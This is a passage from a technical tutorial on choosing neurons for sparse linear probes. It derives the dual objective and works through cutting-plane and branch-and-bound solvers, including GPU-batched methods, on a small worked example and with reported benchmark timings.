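To take the dual, we first treat each token's total tᵢ as a separate variable with the constraint tᵢ = w·xᵢ + b. We then drop these constraints and add a term αᵢ(w·xᵢ + b − tᵢ) to the objective for each token, where αᵢ can be any number. The added terms are zero whenever the constraints hold, so for any choice of the αᵢ, the minimum of the new objective is at most c(s). Because the loss is convex and the constraints are linear, the best choice of the αᵢ makes this minimum equal to c(s).

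For a given α, the new objective splits into parts that can be minimised separately.

Each total tᵢ appears only in ℓ(yᵢ, tᵢ) − αᵢtᵢ, whose minimum over tᵢ is −ℓ*(yᵢ, αᵢ). Here ℓ*(y, α) is the conjugate of the loss, the largest value of αt − ℓ(y, t) over all t. For hinge loss, the conjugate is yα if yα lies between −1 and 0, and infinite otherwise. For squared loss, it is ½α² + yα.

The intercept b appears only in the term b·Σᵢαᵢ. If the αᵢ do not sum to zero, we can choose b to make this term arbitrarily negative, so the best α must satisfy Σᵢαᵢ = 0.

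Each weight wⱼ appears only in wⱼ²/(2γ) + wⱼ(Xⱼ·α), where Xⱼ is the column of neuron j's activations and Xⱼ·α = Σᵢ xᵢⱼαᵢ. This expression has its minimum, −(γ/2)(Xⱼ·α)², at wⱼ = −γ(Xⱼ·α).

A neuron with sⱼ = 0 contributes nothing, so multiplying its term by sⱼ covers both cases:

c(s) = maximum over α with Σᵢαᵢ = 0 of −Σᵢ ℓ*(yᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ sⱼ(Xⱼ·α)²

Class weights change only the first sum. With hinge loss, yᵢαᵢ must then lie between −ρᵢ and 0 instead of between −1 and 0.

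For a fixed α, the expression being maximised is linear in s, so c(s) is the maximum of a collection of linear functions. It is therefore convex wherever each sⱼ is between 0 and 1. The original problem is now to minimise this convex function over the points where every sⱼ is 0 or 1 and at most k of them are 1.

The derivative of c comes from the same formula. At a given s, the linear function for the best α touches c and lies below it everywhere else. Its slope is therefore the slope of c:

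∂c/∂sⱼ = −(γ/2)(Xⱼ·α)²

The slope is never positive, because allowing another neuron cannot make the fit worse. Once α is known, computing the slope takes one sum per neuron, even for neurons outside the support. With hinge loss, several values of α can be equally good if some tokens lie exactly on the margin. Each gives a valid lower bound on c, but the bounds can differ.

The αᵢ show which tokens still need a better fit. With squared loss, −αᵢ is the residual, the label minus the total. With hinge loss, αᵢ is zero for tokens beyond the margin and −ρᵢyᵢ for tokens that are misclassified or inside it. A neuron has a steep slope if its activations line up with these remaining errors.

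For the empty support with balanced classes and hinge loss, every αᵢ is −ρᵢyᵢ, so Xⱼ·α = −(n/2)Δⱼ. The slope is then −γn²Δⱼ²/8, and ranking the neurons by this slope gives the same order as ranking them by absolute mean difference. The prefilter of the previous section therefore uses the same information as the solver's first step. In later steps, the slopes also depend on which neurons are already in the support. In the example with squared loss and γ = 1, the slopes at the empty support are −32 for A and C and 0 for B. Once A is in the support, the slopes are −4.9 for B and −20.7 for C, while those of the four distractors stay at 0.

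The slope gives only the rate at which the objective starts to fall. C has the steeper slope, but adding it in full lowers the objective from 3.22 to 1.88, while adding B instead lowers it to 1.45.

### Fractional values of s

When sⱼ lies between 0 and 1, c(s) still equals the optimal value of the perspective formulation for that s. In the perspective formulation, the weight of neuron j appears in wⱼ²/(2γsⱼ) + wⱼ(Xⱼ·α). The minimum of this over wⱼ is −(γ/2)sⱼ(Xⱼ·α)², the same term as in c(s). Minimising c(s) over fractional s therefore gives the same lower bound as the perspective relaxation, although the program in s alone contains no weights or cone constraints. Xie and Deng proved this for squared loss, and the calculation here works for any convex loss.

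In the example, c(s) has a closed form. Writing g = 8γ, where 8 is the number of tokens,

c(s) = 4 / (1 + g·s_A(1 + g·s_B)/(1 + 4g·s_A + g·s_B) + g·s_C/(1 + g·s_C))

The distractors do not appear because they are uncorrelated with the label and with A, B and C. Setting all the variables to 1 gives the probe on all seven neurons, and minimising over fractional values that add up to at most 2 gives the perspective bound:

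| Squared loss, k = 2 | γ = 1/8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from a large M or an indicator constraint | 2.18 | 1.10 |
| Bound from the perspective formulation | 2.32 | 1.21 |
| Objective of the best pair | 2.35 | 1.45 |

The perspective formulation closes about four fifths of the distance between the weak bound and the true optimum at γ = 1/8, and about a third at γ = 1. The advantage shrinks because a weaker ridge term penalizes large weights less, even on neurons that are only partly selected. *A new perspective on low-rank optimization* describes the perspective bound as nearly exact for most practical cases of best subset selection. That claim is about regression, and the second column shows that the bound's tightness depends on γ.

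Rounding the fractional solution can also give a good support. At γ = 1 the solution has s_B = 1, s_A ≈ 0.69 and s_C ≈ 0.31. At γ = 1/8 it has s_C = 1, s_A = 2/3 and s_B = 1/3. Keeping the two largest values gives the best pair in both cases, but this rounding does not always find the best support.

### The ridge term changes the answer

The best pair in the table is {A, C} at γ = 1/8 and {A, B} at γ = 1. Putting 0s and 1s into the formula for c(s) gives the two objectives:

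c{A, B} = 4(1 + 5g)/(1 + 6g + g²)

c{A, C} = 4(1 + 5g + 4g²)/(1 + 7g + 9g²)

The formula for {A, B} can be checked without the dual. Minimising the objective 4[(1 − w_A)² + (2w_A + w_B)²] + (w_A² + w_B²)/(2γ) over the weights w_A and w_B gives the same value.

| γ | {A, B} | {A, C} |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 1/2 | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.79 |

The two objectives are equal at γ ≈ 0.56. Below this value {A, C} is the best of the 21 pairs, and above it {A, B} is. A probe on {A, B} needs a large negative weight on B to cancel the unwanted signal u, and when γ is small the ridge penalty on that weight outweighs the better fit. A and C each carry some of the label signal, so small weights on both help. When γ is large, {A, B} fits the labels almost perfectly, while the objective for {A, C} never falls below 16/9, or about 1.78.

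Each answer is correct for its own γ. Gurnee and colleagues note that OSP's guarantee holds only for the chosen strength of the ridge term. Lowering γ to save time may change which neurons are selected, and the change tends to favour neurons that predict the label on their own over neurons that help by cancelling each other's noise.

The ridge term also has a statistical purpose. Dedieu and colleagues note that best subset selection without shrinkage overfits when the signal is fairly weak compared with the noise, and that extra shrinkage can reduce the overfitting. The aim is therefore to find a suitable γ, not the largest one the solver can handle.

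The effect of γ also depends on the scale of the activations and the number of tokens. Multiplying every activation by 10 and dividing γ by 100 gives the same problem. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, doubling the number of similar tokens has the same effect as doubling γ, which is why γ appears in the example's formulas only as 8γ.

For the same data and k, the best pair also depends on the loss. With hinge loss, the objective of {A, B} is 5.6 − 3.2γ + 0.05/γ for γ between 1/24 and 7/8, and that of {A, C} is 8/3 + 5/(18γ) for γ of at least 1/6. The two objectives are equal at γ ≈ 0.83, compared with 0.56 under squared loss. At γ = 0.7, the best pair is therefore {A, B} under squared loss and {A, C} under hinge loss.

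Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a small subset of properties and models, then used the best settings everywhere, because tuning each case separately would have taken too much compute. A γ that suits one property may be too strong for another, especially if the activations have a different scale. Bertsimas and colleagues instead tune γ for each problem. They start from a small value, typically proportional to 1/maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖², double it repeatedly, and choose the value that performs best on validation data. In the example, the largest ‖xᵢ‖² is 18, so the values could be 1/18, 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 8/9. With either squared or hinge loss, the first four values select {A, C} and the fifth selects {A, B}. On new tokens of the same eight types, only {A, B} classifies every token correctly, so γ = 8/9 would perform best in validation.

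## Solving it with cutting planes, step by step

The problem is now to minimise c(s) over all supports with at most k neurons. An integer solver cannot do this directly with hinge or logistic loss, because c(s) has no explicit formula and fitting a probe is the only way to find its value at a support. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore use outer approximation, which Duran and Grossmann introduced in 1986 for a related class of programs. It replaces c with a growing collection of cuts, which the solver can handle because they are linear.

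### The loop

Let η stand for the solver's estimate of the objective. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting support s₁ and fit a probe on it.
2. From the fit at the latest support sᵢ, compute c(sᵢ) and the slope ∇c(sᵢ), which has one entry for every neuron on the list.
3. Add the cut η ≥ c(sᵢ) + ∇c(sᵢ)·(s − sᵢ).
4. Find the support, among all those with at most k neurons, that allows the smallest η under the cuts so far.
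5. Fit a probe on that support. If its objective equals η, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The program in step 4 is called the master problem. It has one 0/1 variable per neuron on the list, plus η, so a list of 50 neurons gives 51 variables regardless of the number of tokens in the data set. The number of tokens matters only when the algorithm fits a probe, and each of those probes has at most k weights.

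A cut starts from the objective of the evaluated support and limits how much any change of neurons could improve it. Adding a neuron from outside the support lowers the bound by the size of that neuron's slope. A neuron inside the support has slope −wⱼ²/2γ, because wⱼ = −γ(Xⱼ·α), so removing it raises the bound by exactly the ridge penalty on its weight.

In their 2017 preprint, Bertsimas and colleagues give the algorithm's stopping test backwards. As printed, the loop ends when η is below the objective of the new support, which is normally true from the first round on. It should end when η has risen to that objective.

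### Why the answer is optimal and the search ends

Each cut is one of the linear functions whose maximum is c(s), so no cut can exceed c at any support.

Suppose s* is an optimal support. Every cut is at most c(s*) at s*, so setting s = s* and η = c(s*) satisfies all the cuts. The master problem minimizes η, so its η is at most c(s*). If the support it returns has an objective equal to that η, that support is optimal.

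The loop also always ends, because there are only finitely many supports and every round except possibly the last produces a new one. If the master problem returns a support that the algorithm has already evaluated, that support's cut requires η to be at least its objective, so the stopping test holds.

That argument doesn't rule out the algorithm evaluating every support before it stops, and the number of supports can grow exponentially with k. Bertsimas and colleagues compare this with the simplex method for linear programs, which also takes exponential time in the worst case but usually runs fast.

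### The eight-token example with γ = 1.25

The run below uses squared loss and k = 2 on the eight tokens and seven neurons. It starts at {A, C}, whose best weights are 0.113 for A and 0.422 for C. Subtracting this probe's totals from the labels leaves the residual

0.464y − 0.227u − 0.422v

and α is minus this residual. B equals u, so X_B·α is 8 × 0.227, or 1.813. The slope for B is −(1.25/2) × 1.813², which is −2.053. The same calculation gives −0.005 for A and −0.071 for C. The slopes of the four distractors are again 0. The objective is 1.858, and the cut, with its constants collected, is

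η ≥ 1.934 − 0.005s_A − 2.053s_B − 0.071s_C

With a single cut, we can solve the master problem without a solver by choosing the k neurons with the steepest slopes. Here those are B and C, which gives η = −0.190.

The true objective of {B, C} is 2.095, so the search continues. The slopes there are −10.975 for A, 0 for B and −0.091 for C:

η ≥ 2.186 − 10.975s_A − 0.091s_C

This cut rules out a low objective for any pair without A, and the first cut already does so for any pair without B. Only {A, B} can still have a low objective under both cuts, so the master problem returns it with η = −0.124.

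Fitting a probe on {A, B} gives an objective of 1.267 and the third cut:

η ≥ 2.071 − 0.187s_A − 0.617s_B − 4.014s_C

The master problem returns {A, B} again, now with η = 1.267. That equals the pair's objective, so {A, B} is optimal after three fits.

The table shows the lower bound that each of the three cuts puts on each kind of pair. For each kind, only the highest bound matters.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Cut from {A, C} | Cut from {B, C} | Cut from {A, B} | True objective |
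|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | −0.124 | −8.789 | 1.267 | 1.267 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 1.858 | −8.880 | −2.129 | 1.858 |
| {B, C} | 1 | −0.190 | 2.095 | −2.560 | 2.095 |
| A and a distractor | 4 | 1.929 | −8.789 | 1.884 | 3.216 |
| B and a distractor | 4 | −0.119 | 2.186 | 1.454 | 4.000 |
| C and a distractor | 4 | 1.863 | 2.095 | −1.943 | 2.095 |
| Two distractors | 6 | 1.934 | 2.186 | 2.071 | 4.000 |

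The algorithm never fitted a probe on 18 of the 21 pairs. The first cut alone gives 14 of them a lower bound above 1.267. These are the pairs that combine A or C with a distractor and the pairs of two distractors. The second cut does the same for the other four, which combine B with a distractor. The bounds are often far below the true objectives, but a bound only has to exceed 1.267 to exclude a pair.

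The objective cannot be negative, so the first two lower bounds, −0.190 and −0.124, are weaker than the trivial bound of 0. A program can add the constraint η ≥ 0 from the start. In this example, six pairs would then tie at 0 after the first cut, and the search order would depend on how the solver breaks ties.

If a researcher stops the search early, the answer is the best support found so far, which may not be the latest one. After two fits in this run, the latest pair is {B, C} at 2.095, but the first pair, {A, C}, is better at 1.858.

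### Approximate fits still give valid cuts

The proof does not require α to be the best choice for its support. Any α that sums to zero over the tokens gives a linear lower bound on c, as long as the conjugate of the loss is finite at that α (for hinge loss, each yᵢαᵢ must stay between −ρᵢ and 0). A poor α gives a weaker but still valid cut.

Suppose the fit on {A, B} stops early, with weights of 0.7 and −1.2 instead of 0.683 and −1.242. The residual is then 0.3y − 0.2u, and the resulting cut gives a lower bound of −0.12 on the objective of {A, B}. This bound is valid but barely improves on the −0.124 from the first cut. With weights of 0.68 and −1.24, the bound is 1.261, almost the full value.

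An implementation must therefore compute the whole cut from α. The probe with weights 0.7 and −1.2 has an objective of 1.292. If a program used this number as the constant c(sᵢ) in the cut, the cut would set a lower bound of 1.292 on {A, B}, whose true objective is 1.267. With several such errors, a solver could discard the best support and still report a gap of zero.

An approximate α may also need to be corrected so that it sums to zero. With squared loss, subtracting its mean is enough. With hinge loss, one can shrink the αᵢ of the class with the larger total until the two classes balance, which keeps every αᵢ within its allowed range.

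Bertsimas and colleagues use this freedom to save time on large data sets. They fit the probe on a random tenth of the n observations (or on 2k observations, if that is more), repeat this ten times and average the weights. From the averaged weights they compute an α for the full data set and build a cut from it. If the new cut does not raise the bound at the current support, they discard it and do the exact fit. Without that fallback, the master problem could return the same support repeatedly. In the example, the cut from the weights 0.7 and −1.2 just passes their test, since −0.12 is above −0.124. Solving the master problem would then give {A, B} again, and the search would need a better fit to progress.

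### Lazy constraints

The basic loop solves a new integer program in every round, repeating most of the work from the round before. Modern solvers avoid this with lazy constraints, which the calling code supplies only when a candidate solution violates them.

The solver builds a single branch-and-bound tree for the master problem. At each node, it fixes some neurons in or out and lets the others take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the objective for every support in that branch. It drops the branch if this bound is above the best objective found so far. Whenever the solver reaches a candidate with only 0s and 1s, it calls a user-written function that fits the probe on that support and compares the probe's objective with η. If η is too low, the function returns a new cut, which the solver applies throughout the tree. Branches dropped earlier stay dropped, because a new cut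 can only raise their bounds.

In the example, a solver could proceed like this after the warm start at {A, C}:

- At the root, it finds {B, C} with η = −0.190. The function returns the second cut.
- The best solution is now fractional, with s_A = 0.21, s_B = 1 and s_C = 0.79, so the solver branches on A.
- With A out, the bound is 2.095. This is above 1.858, the objective of {A, C}, so the solver drops 15 pairs at once.
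- With A in, it finds {A, B} with η = −0.124. The function returns the third cut, and the best objective falls to 1.267.
- The solution in this branch is fractional again, with a bound of 0.389, so the solver branches on B. With B out, the bound is 1.858, and it drops the remaining five pairs. With B in, only {A, B} is left.

This takes one tree with five nodes and the same three probe fits as before, whereas the plain loop solved three master problems. The difference is trivial with seven neurons, but on a problem that needs thousands of cuts, the plain loop would have to solve thousands of integer programs.

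### Where to start

Bertsimas and colleagues recommend taking the first support from either the lasso or the rounded solution of the perspective relaxation, which the journal version of their paper calls the Boolean relaxation. The package glmnet computes the lasso quickly for a whole range of penalties. For the relaxation, they have released a solver that Julia Packages' *SubsetSelection* describes as a dual sub-gradient method, which improves α step by step instead of adjusting the weights.

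The example starts at {A, C}, the pair the lasso would supply. As the lasso penalty falls, {A, C} is the first pair of neurons to get nonzero weights, whether or not the activations are scaled first. The relaxation gives a better start here, since its solution at γ = 1.25 is s_B = 1, s_A = 0.73 and s_C = 0.27, which rounds to {A, B}.

Starting at the optimum does not shorten this search, however. The cut from {A, B} still allows {B, C} an objective as low as −2.560, and after the cut from {B, C} the master problem selects {A, C}. The lower bound reaches 1.267 only after this third fit, as before. A good first support gives the solver a low upper bound early, so it can drop more branches, but proving optimality also requires good lower bounds.

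For this reason it helps to begin with several cuts. Bertsimas and colleagues compute the lasso solutions with up to k + 1 variables and add a cut from each of them before the search starts. A support with k + 1 neurons is not an allowed answer, but its cut is valid for the smaller supports too. In the example, the cut from {A, B, C} is

η ≥ 1.488 − 0.113s_A − 0.372s_B − 0.020s_C

and it puts every pair at 1.004 or higher. The cut from {A, C} had left a bound of −0.190. The difference comes from the slope of B. At {A, C} the probe has no way to cancel the signal u, so the slope suggests that B could bring an enormous improvement. With all three neurons in the probe, most of that improvement has already happened.

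Cuts from fractional supports can be even better. One cut at the solution of the relaxation gives a lower bound of 1.073 and puts all 18 pairs that include a distractor above 1.267. Only {A, C} and {B, C} would then remain to be checked against {A, B}. Fischetti and co-authors proposed this kind of start for similar algorithms. Bertsimas and colleagues decided against it because a fractional support can include many variables, and their method is fast because it fits probes on only a few. That objection is strong with 14,858 genes but much weaker after a prefilter, since a probe on all 50 listed neurons is still a small problem.

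### Using the same cuts again

The limit k appears only in the master problem, not in c(s), so a cut found while searching for the best two neurons remains valid when searching for the best three. A researcher who wants the optimal supports for k from 1 to 8, as Gurnee and colleagues did, can keep all the cuts and add to them as k grows.

Changing γ is almost as easy. The ridge term affects a cut only through the factor γ/2 in the slopes, so the program can keep the same α and rescale the slopes to get a valid cut for the new γ. The rescaled cut is usually weaker than one computed from scratch for the new γ, but it takes almost no computation.

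Cuts can also be extended to neurons outside the candidate list, since each slope takes only one sum to compute once α is known. After doubling the list from 50 to 100, a researcher can extend all the old cuts to the 50 new neurons without refitting any probes. A steep slope means the filter should not have dropped that neuron, much as a strong correlation with the residual does.

### Software

The journal version of *Sparse Classification* (2021) ran its tests with the commercial solver Gurobi 8.1.0, called from the programming language Julia (version 1.0) through the modelling package JuMP. The code is public as the package SubsetSelectionCIO.jl, but it may need changes to work with current versions. Gurnee and colleagues published their code and data in the GitHub repository wesg52/sparse-probing-paper.

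Writing the algorithm from scratch is also practical, because it has only two parts: a routine that fits a probe and returns α, and a solver for the master problem. For hinge loss, standard support vector machine software such as LIBSVM can do the first part. If its cost parameter is set to γ, each αᵢ is the dual coefficient it returns, divided by −γ.

Besides Gurobi, Bertsimas and colleagues name CPLEX (commercial) and GLPK (free) as solvers that accept lazy constraints. The plain loop does not need lazy constraints, so it works with any mixed-integer linear programming solver, including the open-source HiGHS and SCIP. For lists of 50 neurons and small k, solving the master problem from scratch in each round may be fast enough.

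A general package can also generate the cuts. JuliaHub's *Pavito* describes a Julia package that builds outer approximations for any mixed-integer convex program by combining a mixed-integer linear solver with a solver for smooth convex problems. For programs with cone constraints, such as the perspective formulation, the page recommends its sister package, Pajarito. Both packages keep the weights as variables, so with hinge loss they need an extra variable per token, which the reduction to c(s) avoids.

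## Branch-and-bound solvers built for sparse classifiers

A solver that adds lazy constraints gets its lower bounds from cuts, and those bounds start out weak. In the eight-token run at γ = 1.25, the bound at the root was −0.190, while the optimum was 1.267. Specialised branch-and-bound solvers search the same kind of tree but solve the perspective relaxation again at every node, which takes more computation per node but gives a much tighter bound.

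The search trees can differ greatly in size. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, tested logistic loss with 1,000 samples, 1,000 variables and k = 10. (GLMs, or generalized linear models, include linear and logistic regression.) The commercial solver Gurobi approximated the loss with cuts. It examined 597,933 nodes in two hours and still had an optimality gap of 54%. Their solver proved optimality in 140 seconds after 1,121 nodes.

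### Branching on one neuron at a time

As in the tree with lazy constraints, each node includes some neurons, excludes others and leaves the rest undecided. Here the solver computes the node's lower bound from the perspective relaxation with those choices fixed. It then rounds the fractional solution to a support and fits a probe on that support. This may lower U, the best objective found so far. If the node's bound is at least U, the solver drops the node. Otherwise it branches on an undecided neuron.

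In the example with squared loss, k = 2 and γ = 1.25, the relaxation at the root has weights of 0.54 on A, −0.98 on B and 0.20 on C, and its objective is 1.073. Keeping the two largest weights gives {A, B}, and fitting a probe on that pair sets U to 1.267. The solver branches on B, which has the largest weight:

- With B out, the bound is 1.858, so the solver drops 15 pairs.
- With B in, the bound is still 1.073, and the solver branches on A.
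- With B in and A out, the bound is 2.095, so the solver drops five more pairs.
- With both in, only {A, B} is left.

This tree has five nodes, the same as the tree with lazy constraints, but its first bound is only 15% below the optimum. The tighter bound matters much more when there are 50 or 16,384 neurons.

### A valid bound from an unfinished solve

Solvers for large problems improve the weights step by step and stop before reaching the exact optimum of the relaxation. The objective at that point is slightly above the optimum, so it is not a valid lower bound. The solvers instead compute the bound from α, the vector used to build the cuts, which has one number per token.

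For any valid α, the lower bound on a support falls by (γ/2)(Xⱼ·α)² for each neuron j in that support. Within a branch, the lowest possible value comes from the neurons that are already in plus the undecided neurons with the largest terms. If q neurons are in, the bound for the node is

−Σᵢ ℓ*(yᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) × (the sum of (Xⱼ·α)² over the neurons that are in, plus the k − q largest values among the undecided neurons)

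This is the minimum of a single cut over the branch. Solving the relaxation amounts to finding the cut with the highest minimum.

At the root of the example, the first part of this formula is 1.668. The terms are 0.381 for B and 0.214 each for A and C. A and C tie for second place, and the relaxation splits that place between them, so the bound is 1.668 − 0.381 − 0.214 = 1.073.

With B excluded, the same α gives a bound of 1.668 − 0.214 − 0.214 = 1.240 without a new solve. This is just below U = 1.267, so the solver has to improve α, but it can drop the branch as soon as the bound passes U, without continuing to the full 1.858.

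Liu and colleagues use both this rule and its opposite. If the relaxation's objective at the current weights is already below U, the solver branches at once, because more steps cannot raise the bound above U. Each node also starts from its parent's weights, which are usually close to its own solution.

### Where the time goes

Computing a cut requires fitting a probe on k neurons and making one pass over the other neurons to get the slopes. Computing a node bound takes many steps, and each step uses all the tokens and every neuron the node has not excluded. With 16,000 tokens and 16,000 neurons, one step multiplies the activation matrix by the weights and its transpose by α, which takes about 512 million multiplications. Cuts also stay valid across the whole tree and for other values of k, whereas a node bound applies only to its own branch.

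On large problems, computing the node bounds therefore takes most of the running time. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) reports that this step took 99.6% of the time on a problem with 89,989 variables and only 11 nodes. The share is much lower when the matrix is small and the tree is large. In a run with 500 variables and 3.76 million nodes, the bounds took 11% of the time, while branching and creating new nodes took 73%. A probe on 50 prefiltered neurons has a very small matrix, so if its search needs many nodes, most of the time will probably go to managing the tree.

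### Earlier solvers

Dedieu and colleagues pair integrality generation, their exact method for classifiers, with two fast heuristics: local swaps and coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time. fastSparse, the 2022 search method by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, is only a heuristic.

Two other exact solvers handle only squared loss. L0BnB, by Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab, uses its own branch-and-bound code and computes node bounds by coordinate descent. It adds a fixed penalty for each selected variable instead of setting a limit k, so a researcher who wants exactly three neurons has to try several penalties. For some values of k, there may be no penalty whose optimal solution has k variables.

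OKRidge (2023) does take a limit k. It writes the relaxation as a saddle-point problem, with a minimum over the choice of neurons and a maximum over α, like the formula for c(s). It computes its bounds with ADMM, which splits a problem into easier parts and alternates between them. It finds its first support by beam search, which adds one variable at a time and keeps the best few partial supports at each step.

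Liu and colleagues point out that neither kind of bound suits a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Coordinate descent has to update the weights in sequence, and ADMM has to solve systems of linear equations. For a probe, the restriction to squared loss is a bigger drawback, because squared loss suits classification poorly.

### An exact proximal step

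Commercial solvers usually solve the perspective relaxation with an interior-point method. This method must solve a system of linear equations at every step, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables, and it cannot make good use of the parent node's solution. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) replaces it with a proximal gradient method, which repeats two operations. The gradient step moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss. The proximal step then shrinks them to account for the ridge term and the limit k.

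Suppose the gradient step leaves four neurons with weights of 3, 2, 1.8 and 0.5, k is 2, and the ridge term would halve the weight of a selected neuron. Keeping the two largest weights would give 1.5, 1, 0 and 0. But neurons can be partly in, so this is not the right answer for the relaxation. The exact proximal step works on the amounts to subtract:

1. Sort the weights by size. The top two would lose half their size and the others would lose everything, so the amounts are 1.5, 1, 1.8 and 0.5.
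2. Check that the amounts never increase down the list. Here the third is larger than the second.
3. Merge the two neurons that break the order and give them a common amount. In this case it is (2 + 1.8)/3 = 1.27, where the 3 counts both neurons and adds one for the single ridge term they share.
4. Repeat until the order is right, then subtract. The new weights are 1.5, 0.73, 0.53 and 0.

The second and third neurons share one place, with s values of 0.58 and 0.42. The procedure gives an exact result and, apart from the sorting, takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For 100,000 variables it took about 0.01 seconds, while general conic solvers took several seconds to minutes.

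The method also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step. Momentum speeds up the early steps but can make the weights overshoot and oscillate, so the 2025 version resets it whenever the objective rises. This older heuristic requires evaluating the perspective penalty at every step, and the 2025 version includes a fast, exact way to do that too.

On eight CPU cores, the solver proved optimality in 79 seconds for a synthetic linear regression problem with 16,000 samples, 16,000 variables and k = 10, and in 626 seconds for a synthetic logistic regression problem of the same size. The commercial solver MOSEK finished neither within the 1,800-second limit. On DOROTHEA, a drug-discovery data set with 1,150 samples and 91,598 variables after cleaning, logistic regression with k = 15 took the solver 91 seconds and MOSEK 634 seconds. These runs used a deliberately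 simple branch-and-bound program without the extra techniques of commercial solvers, so the advantage probably comes from the fast bounds.

### Restarts with a proof

The March 2026 paper changes the rule for resetting the momentum. The solver now resets it whenever the current node's duality gap has shrunk by a fixed factor since the last reset. This gap is the difference between the relaxation's objective at the current weights and the lower bound from α, both of which are available at every step. It is separate from the optimality gap of the whole search.

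Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges linearly with this restart rule, meaning that each reduction of the gap by the same factor takes at most a fixed number of additional steps. Without restarts, the standard guarantee for the momentum method is that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² after t steps, so guaranteeing an error 100 times smaller takes about 10 times as many steps. The proof also covers the lower bound, which matters because the solver can only drop a node once its bound is high enough.

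In theory the best factor is e², about 7.4. The paper reports that e³, about 20, can work better in practice, because each restart discards momentum that the method must rebuild.

A GPU speeds up the matrix multiplications in each step. For one logistic relaxation with 16,000 samples and variables, the time fell from 12 seconds to 1. With 1,000 samples and variables, it rose from 0.07 to 0.28 seconds, because moving data between the processors took more time than the GPU saved. Therefore, sending one node at a time to a GPU would not help with a list of 50 neurons unless the number of tokens is very large.

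### Thousands of nodes at once

Liu and Lodi make better use of the GPU by processing many nodes together. The CPU keeps the tree, the list of open nodes and the best support. It sends the GPU a batch of nodes as a matrix with one column of weights per node, so the GPU can do the gradient steps for the whole batch in two large matrix multiplications.

The proximal step is harder to batch across nodes because each node has different neurons fixed in or out of the probe. The solver gives every fixed neuron a sort value of minus infinity, which keeps all the columns the same length and puts those neurons at the bottom. One fast sorting routine can then handle the whole batch, and a small program does the merging for each column.

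Finding supports and choosing where to branch also had to move to the GPU. Liu and Lodi prove that the fractional s values follow directly from the relaxed weights. In the example, the weights at the root are 22/41 for A, −40/41 for B and 8/41 for C. B's weight is large enough in magnitude that its s value is 1. A and C split the remaining 1 in proportion to their weights, which gives 22/30 = 0.73 and 8/30 = 0.27, the same values as the relaxation. The solver can therefore round and branch using only the magnitudes of the weights.

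The batch size depends on the GPU's memory and ranged from 256 nodes on DOROTHEA to 65,536 on the smallest regression problem. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 variables, larger batches reduced the running time up to about 1,000 nodes for linear regression and 33,000 for logistic regression. A batched search can examine more nodes than a sequential one, because it starts work on some that a sequential search might have dropped after finding a better support. On DOROTHEA with k = 25, the batched search examined 259 nodes in 224 seconds, while the earlier solver examined 177 in 339 seconds.

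### Reported times for logistic loss

All times below are for runs that closed the optimality gap. OKGLM is the open-source solver that processes one node at a time on a GPU and comes from the 2025 and March 2026 work. The correlations are between neighbouring variables in the synthetic data.

| Source | Data | Samples | Variables | k | Hardware | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
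| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | synthetic, correlation 0.5 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 8 CPU cores | 626 s | MOSEK: unfinished at 1,800 s limit |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | DOROTHEA | 1,150 | 91,598 | 15 | 8 CPU cores | 91 s | MOSEK: 634 s |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | synthetic, correlation 0.5 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | A100 GPU | 88 s | Gurobi: 35% gap after 7,200 s |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | DOROTHEA | 2,300 | 89,989 | 25 | A100 GPU | 84 s | Gurobi: 0.12% gap after 7,200 s |
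| Liu and Lodi, May 2026 | synthetic, correlation 0.9 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | A100 GPU | 101 s | OKGLM: 7,790 s |
| Liu and Lodi, May 2026 | synthetic, correlation 0.9 | 500 | 500 | 10 | A100 GPU | 4,348 s | MOSEK: 6.7% gap after 10,800 s |
| Liu and Lodi, May 2026 | DOROTHEA | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | A100 GPU | 2,198 s | OKGLM: 0.06% gap after 10,800 s |

Gurobi and MOSEK ran on CPUs, so the rows with a GPU compare hardware as well as algorithms. On a CPU, the March 2026 paper's solver took 281 seconds on the synthetic problem with 16,000 variables, still much faster than Gurobi. The comparison with OKGLM is fairer because both solvers used the GPU. On the synthetic problem with 500 variables, OKGLM's gap was 70% at the time limit. Liu and Lodi note that OKGLM stops some bounds early, which can make its final gap look worse than those of the commercial solvers. Batching does not help when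 the tree is tiny. On DOROTHEA with k = 5, OKGLM took 19 seconds and the batched solver took 34.

The synthetic problem with 500 variables was the hardest, although it was the smallest. Liu and Lodi attribute this to the number of samples, which fell along with the number of variables. The batched solver needed 3,865 nodes with 16,000 samples and 3.76 million with 500. Collecting more labelled tokens may therefore shorten a probe's search, even though each step takes longer.

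A strong ridge penalty helps explain why DOROTHEA, with almost 90,000 variables, needed only a few hundred nodes at k = 25, since strong shrinkage makes the relaxation tighter. The 2026 papers use a penalty of λ‖w‖² with λ = 1, which corresponds to γ = 1/2, but they first scale every variable so that its squares add up to 1. With 2,300 samples, this is equivalent to γ = 1/4,600 for variables with a standard deviation of 1. The synthetic variables have a standard deviation of 1 and use γ = 1/2, so their penalty is much weaker.

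### Using these solvers for a probe

The problem with 16,000 samples and 16,000 variables is nearly as large as probing a full layer of 16,384 neurons on 16,000 labelled tokens. At eight bytes per number, the activations for that layer take about 2 GB, which fits easily on an A100. An exact search over a whole layer, without the mean difference filter, is therefore feasible in terms of size.

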